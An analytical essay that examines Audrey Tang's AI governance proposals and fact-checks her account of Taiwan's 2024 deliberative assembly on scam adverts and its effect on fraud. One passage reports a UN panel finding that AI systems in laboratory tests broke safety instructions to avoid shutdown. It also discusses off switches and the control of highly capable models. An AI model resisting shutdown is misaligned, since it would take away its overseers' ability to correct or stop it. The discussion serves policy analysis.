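- **To know.** When AI affects hiring, shifts, promotion, benefits, education or public services, people should know that it is in use, who is accountable, and whose data is shaping the decision.
- **To contest.** People should be able to challenge a result without a degree in computer science. Appeals must lead to a repair, such as a correction, compensation, a change of policy or the withdrawal of the system.

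The right to contest depends on the right to know, since people cannot appeal against a decision-maker they do not know about. The right to learn is different because it requires money and a forecast of which jobs will disappear. Tang did not say who should provide either.

She then gave six questions for judging any AI system. They come from Civic AI, her Oxford research project with Caroline Green, and each corresponds to a principle in Tang and Green's *6-Pack of Care*.

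| Principle | Question to the senators |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Are we hearing the people closest to the harm? |
| Responsibility | Is a named person or body accountable? |
| Competence | Does the system work in its setting? |
| Responsiveness | Do the people affected have recourse? |
| Solidarity | Does it build cooperation, or tie users to one supplier? |
| Symbiosis | Does it know when to stop? |

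The first four principles follow the phases of care that the American scholars Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto set out in 1990: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and checking how the person responds. Tang and Green added the fifth to extend this cycle across organisations, and the sixth to keep each system local and temporary. They think a principle matters only if it changes who can object, who must answer or what happens after a failure.

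Tang turned the questions into legal requirements for high-impact systems, including records of how a system reached a decision, independent audits, public reports of incidents, and sunset clauses, which make a permission expire unless somebody renews it. She also said a democratic system must be "interruptible", meaning the people in charge must be able to pause, override or retire it without cutting off services that others depend on. A welfare office that has replaced its caseworkers with software can meet that last condition only if it keeps a working alternative.

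An earlier witness that day, a Mr Nolan from an international human rights organisation, asked for outright bans on some uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, in which police use AI to forecast crimes. Tang's programme is mostly procedural and named no forbidden use. An appeal usually comes after the harm, and people under secret surveillance may never learn that they have anything to contest. Her procedures are better suited to decisions about hiring or benefits, where the person knows the outcome and a mistake can be corrected.

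Senator McCallum quoted a 2024 UN report on the lack of global AI governance and asked the witnesses to comment. Tang agreed that a patchwork of principles would not govern AI. Instead of another universal principle, she recommended "enforceable duties" that let people test the existing principles in each field. Democracies could keep their own laws but share standards for audits, for reporting incidents and for marking the origin of synthetic media, so that an auditor's report from Taipei would make sense in Ottawa. This develops the shared warning format she proposed in 2023 for her "race to safety". Each parliament would still have to pass a law to turn a common standard into a duty, and Nolan told the same committee that the European Union was weakening its own rules on registering high-risk systems.

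Tang cited Taiwan's assembly on scam adverts when asked for an example of governing AI jointly with the public. She was also asked how Canada could support Indigenous control of data, and said that Taiwan's 16 Indigenous nations should own the data in their languages and use alignment assemblies to decide how AI enters their communities. This is the second half of what she called democratic alignment in 2023, with more emphasis on ownership.

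She also recommended small, single-purpose models, because training one model for everything "from folding our proteins to folding our laundry" wastes energy. Small models do save energy on narrow tasks, but a local chatbot is usually adapted from a larger model that a company has already used energy to train.

Tang later published an edited version of the testimony, Tang (2026), in *A Good Enough Ancestor*. It differs from the official record in places, once in substance. In the Senate's transcript, she says that Taiwan offered software vendors subsidies of up to 80%. In her version, the subsidy goes to the businesses that buy the software, "not to vendors". The change may well correct a slip, but it is not marked, so the Senate's transcript is the better guide to what the senators heard.

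### Who controls a system

World Summit AI, a commercial conference in Amsterdam, billed Tang for its opening panel in October 2026 and published her written answers beforehand. In *Who Really Controls AI?* (Tang 2026), she argued that control belongs to whoever sets "the evaluation, the reward function and the recourse", rather than to whoever owns the most advanced model. The evaluation is the test a system must pass, the reward function is the score that training teaches it to raise, and recourse is what an injured person can demand. She thinks the important divide among both public and private institutions is between those whose systems outsiders can inspect, appeal against and switch off, and those that ask for trust and offer no remedy.

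She defined national sovereignty over AI in the same way, as people's right to inspect a system that makes decisions about them, to leave it for another, to repair it and to receive an answer. Her "airplane mode" test was to switch off the network and see whether the system still worked for the people who run it. She said that a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could already run a capable model. Her checklist for companies consisted of a second supplier, an audit trail that an outsider can read, a contractual right to leave, and a drill in which staff practise working with a lesser system. The drill would show whether a system is interruptible in the sense she had explained to the senators.

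Tang's definition of control is persuasive for a hospital or a ministry, which can choose its tests and name the person who answers to a patient. It is less persuasive for the most advanced models. Tang's family runs a small AI on its own hardware and has set its reward to "sleep more, scroll less". A hospital that rents an advanced model cannot set its reward, because the developer did that during training, so by Tang's definition the developer keeps a large share of the control.

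### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Tang cited two new UN bodies to support these answers. The first, a scientific panel of 40 members, released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Most of her quotations from it are accurate. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) does describe most member states as dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. It also counts over 40 types of governance instrument and finds that they rarely measure real-world effects. The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

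In one sentence, however, Tang combined the finding on concentration from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with a claim that every consequential deployment "still requires a human institution to sign off". The panel's executive summary does not contain this claim, and its governance chapter casts doubt on it, warning that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement and that AI agents increasingly act with little supervision. Tang wants sign-off to be required, but the panel did not find that institutions already provide it.

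The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries took part, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Tang wrote that the process drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that only governments put capacity-building first, while almost everyone else put safety first. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, confirms this but refers to "most other groups" rather than almost everyone else.

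She added that those who made the submissions had worked from a shared evidence base. That is very unlikely if she meant the panel's report, because the consultations began in January and the report came out five days before the meeting. ITU reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the opening session that the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table". Taiwan has no seat, but Tang did not raise this in Amsterdam's interview, and she did not claim to have taken part in either body.

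### Whether to slow down

In September 2026 the Japanese news programme Hōdō 1930 asked Tang whether it was time to put the brakes on AI. She answered that growing capability was good in itself, and that the danger was society's ability to check it falling behind. In the *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (Tang, 2026), she compared AI to transport, which ranges from bicycles to rockets. She said that translation, which she considers known to be safe, should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" should go to the safe kinds instead.

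Tang presented this as an alternative to slowing everything down, but for the most advanced developers it would effectively mean stopping. She said in the same interview that the hardest AI to check is the kind that can do anything and whose owners let it decide what to do. The leading companies mainly sell general-purpose models, and they own or rent the computing power. Tang did not say who would make them redirect it.

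It is also hard to tell which technologies are safe. At a public event in Taiwan in August, Tang advised experimenting freely where a mistake can be undone and demanding more testing, accountability and institutional limits where it cannot (Tang 2026, *2026-08-29 Platform Originals*). This is a sensible way to rank risks, but an engineer applying it when CFC refrigerants were new would have classed them as safe. Tang recalled on Japanese television that people had welcomed CFCs as safer than earlier refrigerants and only later discovered that they destroy the ozone layer.

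In a talk in Japan in July, recorded by the public archive SayIt (2026), Tang mentioned a more direct proposal about the most capable models, a declaration called "Pacing the Frontier". The declaration, whose signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort on the technical and governance problems these models raise. Tang said that her own work at Oxford focused on the *kami* of Japanese tradition, the small spirits of particular rivers and villages, rather than on superintelligence, which she called a false idol. In Civic AI, a "Kami" is a small AI system that serves one community, which can inspect it, correct it and switch it off.

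Tang and Green largely accept the objection that a thousand well-governed village systems do nothing to restrain a dangerous model in a company's data centre. They write that Civic AI "complements frontier alignment", the work of making the most advanced models behave as intended, but does not replace that work or solve the control problem from inside such a model. Civic AI covers places where AI already acts on people, such as care homes, classrooms and councils. They also concede that running a system locally does not prove that the community controls it.

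Plenty of harm happens in those places, and a council that insists on an exit clause and an audit trail protects its residents whatever the laboratories do. If enough buyers insisted, developers would have a commercial reason to build systems that people can check. But buyers have this influence only over what companies sell. On Japanese television, Tang said OpenAI had used a large model, Sol, to carry out the later training of a smaller one, Luna, with only brief instructions from researchers. She thought this was tolerable because the smaller model was less capable, and said that people worry more about a large model training a larger one. Such training happens inside the company, before any council or care home signs a contract.

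An off switch also works only if the AI system does not prevent people from using it. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that in laboratory tests AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. A family can unplug the laptop that runs its Kami, but the panel noted that once a developer has released a highly capable open model, nobody can withdraw it from those who have copied it. When Tang defended ROOST, she said that openness and security reinforce each other when a problem is "defense-dominant", meaning that shared tools help defenders more than attackers. Spam filters probably meet that condition, but she has not shown that the most capable models do.

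## The scam-advert assembly: Tang's account and the record

The assembly on scam adverts that Tang described to the Canadian Senate took place in March 2024. It is the example she gives foreign audiences most often. Readers can use the organisers' long report to check what the participants supported, and counts from three Taiwanese authorities to check what happened to the adverts.

The adverts ran mostly on Meta's sites, such as Facebook, and used the names and faces of well-known business people to promote share tips. Some were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person. Telephone and online fraud cases reached a record of more than 20,000 in 2023, according to the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. The National Police Agency found that 97.9% of victims of fake investments in July 2024 had come across the scam through Meta adverts. In about 80% of cases the fraudsters then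 moved the conversation to the messaging app LINE.

Takedown requests had not solved the problem. Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau asked platforms to remove 76,018 adverts between late June 2023 and 13 March 2024. The companies met every deadline, so none paid a fine, but adverts with the same content kept reappearing. The police complained that the platforms only reacted to reports and did not control adverts at the source.

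### One afternoon in March 2024

The Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a deliberative poll, in which a sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject and then answer again. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) describes how a team at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran it with Stanford University. Text invitations went from the government's official number to 200,000 randomly generated mobile numbers, and 1,760 valid replies came back. On 23 March, 447 people joined 44 online groups of about ten. Twelve groups were for people in digital occupations. Everyone watched two short films, and each group chose two questions for a panel of experts. Of the participants, 436 completed both questionnaires.

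Software moderated the groups, timing the speakers, prompting quiet people to talk and keeping a transcript. Tang has called it "a glorified chess clock", which is a fair description and supports her claim that AI only facilitated the discussions.

Tang was less accurate about what the groups had to do. In the Senate of Canada's *Senate Standing Committee on Human Rights* (2026), the transcript of her testimony, she says that participants had to convince the nine others at their table "before their idea bubbles up". According to the organisers' report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers designed the policy options in advance and participants rated them individually from 0 to 10, so a proposal did not need a table's agreement to count.

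### Who answered the text message

Tang told the senators that the 447 were "statistically the same as the wider polity", which she changed to "statistically similar" in her edited version. Even that is generous, because only 0.88% of the people invited had replied.

A low response rate biases a sample only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Suppose half the public favours a measure, and 1.2% of its supporters answer the text but only 0.56% of its opponents do. The overall response rate is still 0.88%, but 68% of those who reply are supporters.

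The organisers selected participants by gender, age and region, and later weighted the results on the same three traits. This corrects for young people replying more often than old people, but not for differences among people of the same age, gender and region, such as an interest in AI or trust in the government that sent the text. According to the organisers' report, about 88% of participants had a college degree or more, and 92.7% needed a computer or the internet for work. The organisers had aimed for 53.6%, the national share of workers who do. People who have learned to distrust unexpected text messages were probably also scarce, and their views matter in a discussion of fraud.

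The organisers could have tested for hidden bias by asking participants questions whose national answers were already known, such as how they had voted, and by telephoning some of the people who never replied. Without these checks, the results show only what several hundred educated, connected volunteers thought after an afternoon's discussion.

### What the participants supported

The official subject was AI and "information integrity", which is how Tang described it to Stanford students four days later, in archive.tw's *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* (2024). In the Senate she said that more than 85% had agreed to a set of ideas including joint liability for platforms, identity checks on customers, and slower connections for foreign platforms that ignored the liability rules. None of these ideas appears in the survey questions in the organisers' report, and none of the questions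 concerns scam adverts.

Fraud may still have come up in the discussions. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly* lists preventing the spread of "false and fraudulent information" among the outcomes. Tang's message to the Seoul summit, shown five days before the assembly, included labels on AI-generated content and citizen oversight of fact-checking, which both match questions in the published survey. It also included compulsory digital signatures for advertisers, which match no question in the survey.

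The 85% figure probably comes from the questions about responsibility. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. Participants could agree with both statements, and at least 71.5% must have done so, because the two figures add up to 171.5%. The survey had no question about whether the remaining 15% could "live with" the majority's view, as Tang said they could.

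Most of this support existed before the discussion began. Agreement that the government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI damages information integrity fell from 89.9% to 85.5% during the afternoon. The biggest change was in support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, which fell from 83.1% to 55.6%. In her October 2026 interview for World Summit AI, Tang called this increased caution the clearest shift.

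That drop is the best argument for holding an assembly. Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang for the American legal publication Lawfare, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, by pointing out that polls give only broad indications of how people judge different proposals for regulating AI. An ordinary poll of this group would have found overwhelming support for disclosure, but much of that support disappeared after an afternoon of questions. It is harder to say how much of the change came from the discussion, because the organisers reported no control group that answered the questionnaire twice without deliberating, and support for most of the other proposals also fell.

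### From the assembly to the law

Tang told the Senate that "we implemented" the assembly's ideas, and said elsewhere, "We made it into law." The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister of Digital Affairs Audrey Tang Attended the Copenhagen Democracy Summit* (2024), published while she was still minister, likewise presents the participants' consensus as the source of Articles 30 to 32 of the draft anti-fraud act. The organisers' report is more careful, stating only that the results "correspond to" the draft.

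By October 2026 Tang was more careful too. She said the assembly had secured "a response path, not pre-commitment to implement", meaning that the authorities had agreed to respond to the results but had not promised to adopt them. She described its contribution as "agenda-setting, scrutiny and legitimacy" alongside a Cabinet bill that was already in progress.

The record supports this later version. According to the police statement whose figures stop ten days before the assembly, the Cabinet had already called ministries together to draft a bill on platforms. Joint liability was older still, since Tang had praised a Taiwanese law that imposed it in 2023. The act matches the assembly most closely in requiring disclosure when an advert contains an AI-generated image of a person, because 89.7% of participants wanted labels or watermarks on AI-generated content. But labels were already on the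 government's list. Digital signatures did not end up compulsory, as the ministry's rules on advertiser identity also accept other methods, including one-time passwords and bank-account checks.

In the October interview, Tang also said the assembly had handed the public "the pen" and turned people into "authors". The participants are better described as reviewers, since they rated options the organisers had written, and officials were already drafting a law at the time.

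### Why the adverts fell

Tang's October figures show impersonation adverts falling from about 38,000 a week to 1,685, a drop of 96%. She said the figures covered only "regulated channels" and gave no date for the lower one. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) gives a peak of 38,139 a week in 2024 and an average of about 670 in June 2026, a fall of 98%. This is consistent with her claim to the Senate of a fall of more than 90%. The ministry's count doesn't match her statement in another talk, recorded by Tang, that there were "no deepfake scams anymore" on social media. However, the ministry counts impersonation of any kind, so its figures don't show how many of the adverts were deepfakes.

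The count also depends on how many adverts the ministry scans. In mid-March 2024 its software scanned over 10,000 adverts a day and flagged about 1,000, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda has developed fraud analysis and AI anti-fraud radar tools*. By May a ministry system was inspecting 30,000 items a day and reporting 5,000 to 10,000, according to GovInsider's *Taiwan’s digital ministry uses AI to combat online fraud and deep fakes*. Better detection therefore probably explains part of the rise to the 2024 peak. The police had also noticed fraudsters hiding references to the celebrity deep in the text or behind a link, where a scanner might miss them.

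Other official counts show a smaller improvement or none. The police figures come from the National Police Agency's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024) and, a year later, from the Taipei Times. The financial regulator's figures come from 陳于晴, a reporter for the financial news site 鉅亨網, and the ministry's figures come from the Taipei Times.

| Authority | What it counted | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
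|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Digital Affairs | Celebrity impersonation adverts detected in a week, May 2024 and June 2025 | From over 30,000 to under 1,000, down about 97% |
| Police | Scam adverts removed by Meta, April to June | From 46,517 to 26,074, down 44% |
| Financial regulator | Scam adverts on Meta and Google reported, January to May | Up 7.1%, to 23,330 |

The police and the regulator count investment scams of all kinds, and their totals also vary with their own effort. But in the police count for 2025, about 86% of the adverts removed used the images or supposed endorsements of well-known people. If that share applies to the second quarter, there were more than 1,700 such adverts a week, well above what the ministry's scanner was finding in June. The adverts very likely became rarer, but the ministry's 97% figure does not measure how much less fraud people saw.

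Several other measures could explain the decline. The ministry's scanning began in December 2023, before the assembly. In late May 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a reporting mailbox for celebrities whose identities scammers had used. Shan reported in June, in *Ministry to build fraud-reporting system*, that legislators were also pressing the ministry. That summer parliament passed the anti-fraud act, which made platforms verify advertisers' identities. The public reporting platform opened on 30 September 2024 and had confirmed 542,082 pieces of fraudulent content by July 2026.

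Meta also removed 10.9 million scam adverts in Taiwan, or about 88,000 a week, between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026). It had introduced facial recognition to catch misused celebrity images. According to Mashdigi's *Meta removed 7.8 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*, reports of fraudulent adverts had fallen by more than half worldwide in 15 months. Some of Taiwan's improvement would therefore probably have happened without a Taiwanese law or the assembly.

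Some of the fraud moved elsewhere. Mashdigi reported that scam groups were turning from adverts to private messages, and Taiwan News reported in May 2025 that cases involving LINE and scam websites were rising, although Meta's platforms still accounted for nearly 93% of confirmed scams. Scam calls and texts, however, fell by 37% in 2025, according to a caller-identification company quoted by CNA, Taiwan's national news agency. Still, 75% of respondents in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey* (2026) had received suspicious messages about investments.

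To isolate the assembly's effect, a researcher would first compare the drafts of Articles 30 to 32 from before and after 23 March 2024 and look for a record of officials citing the participants. If the drafts did not change, the assembly could still have helped by making the bill easier to pass. Participants' trust in the ministry rose by 9.2 points to 68.2%, but legislators answer to millions of people who did not take part. Measuring the law's effect would require weekly detections divided by the number of adverts scanned, the date each measure took effect, and the trend in a neighbouring country where the same platforms operate under different rules.

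### Whether the method travels

Tang believes other countries can easily copy the software but find it harder to establish a response path. In the October interview, Tang gave three examples of the method spreading. Engaged California, a state programme for public deliberation, "grew from the same lineage". More than 100 Japanese municipalities use AI to make sense of their public deliberations. Team Mirai, a young Japanese party built around such technology, holds 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house.

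These examples support the first half of her explanation, that the tools spread, but provide little evidence about the second. A count of municipalities using software does not show how many changed a decision because of it. Team Mirai's 2.4% share of the chamber's seats shows that some voters like the idea, but a party that size cannot commit a ministry to answering anyone. Igarashi's *Audrey Tang calls for AI to be trained in spirit of cooperation* reports that Tang exchanges views with the party's leader, Takahiro Anno, so she has a stake in the Japanese experiment.

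She also said that every successful consultation in Taiwan had a response path before it began, and that tools without one "change nothing". Successful cases alone cannot prove this, and a fair test would include consultations that failed despite having a response path and others that succeeded without one.

Research from other countries supports this. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy to which Tang contributed, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam examine online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. They warn that platforms can attract plenty of activity but give people no real influence unless institutions commit to them. Taiwan's earlier online consultations had the same weakness. vTaiwan, the process used for the 2015 consultation on Uber, could not make the government adopt its recommendations.

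The ministry made only a modest commitment to respond to the assembly in 2024. It called the participants' views "important references" and promised a meeting with interested parties in late April. It held one on 17 April, where international technology companies said they were willing to submit their language models for government evaluation and described detection tools they had already built or were about to introduce. Ministries must respond to any proposal on Join, Taiwan's petition website, that gathers enough signatures, typically 5,000, but the assembly's participants had no such right to a response. The organisers' report lists ten of their concerns, including how Taiwan could enforce fines on foreign companies, but contains no point-by-point reply from the government.
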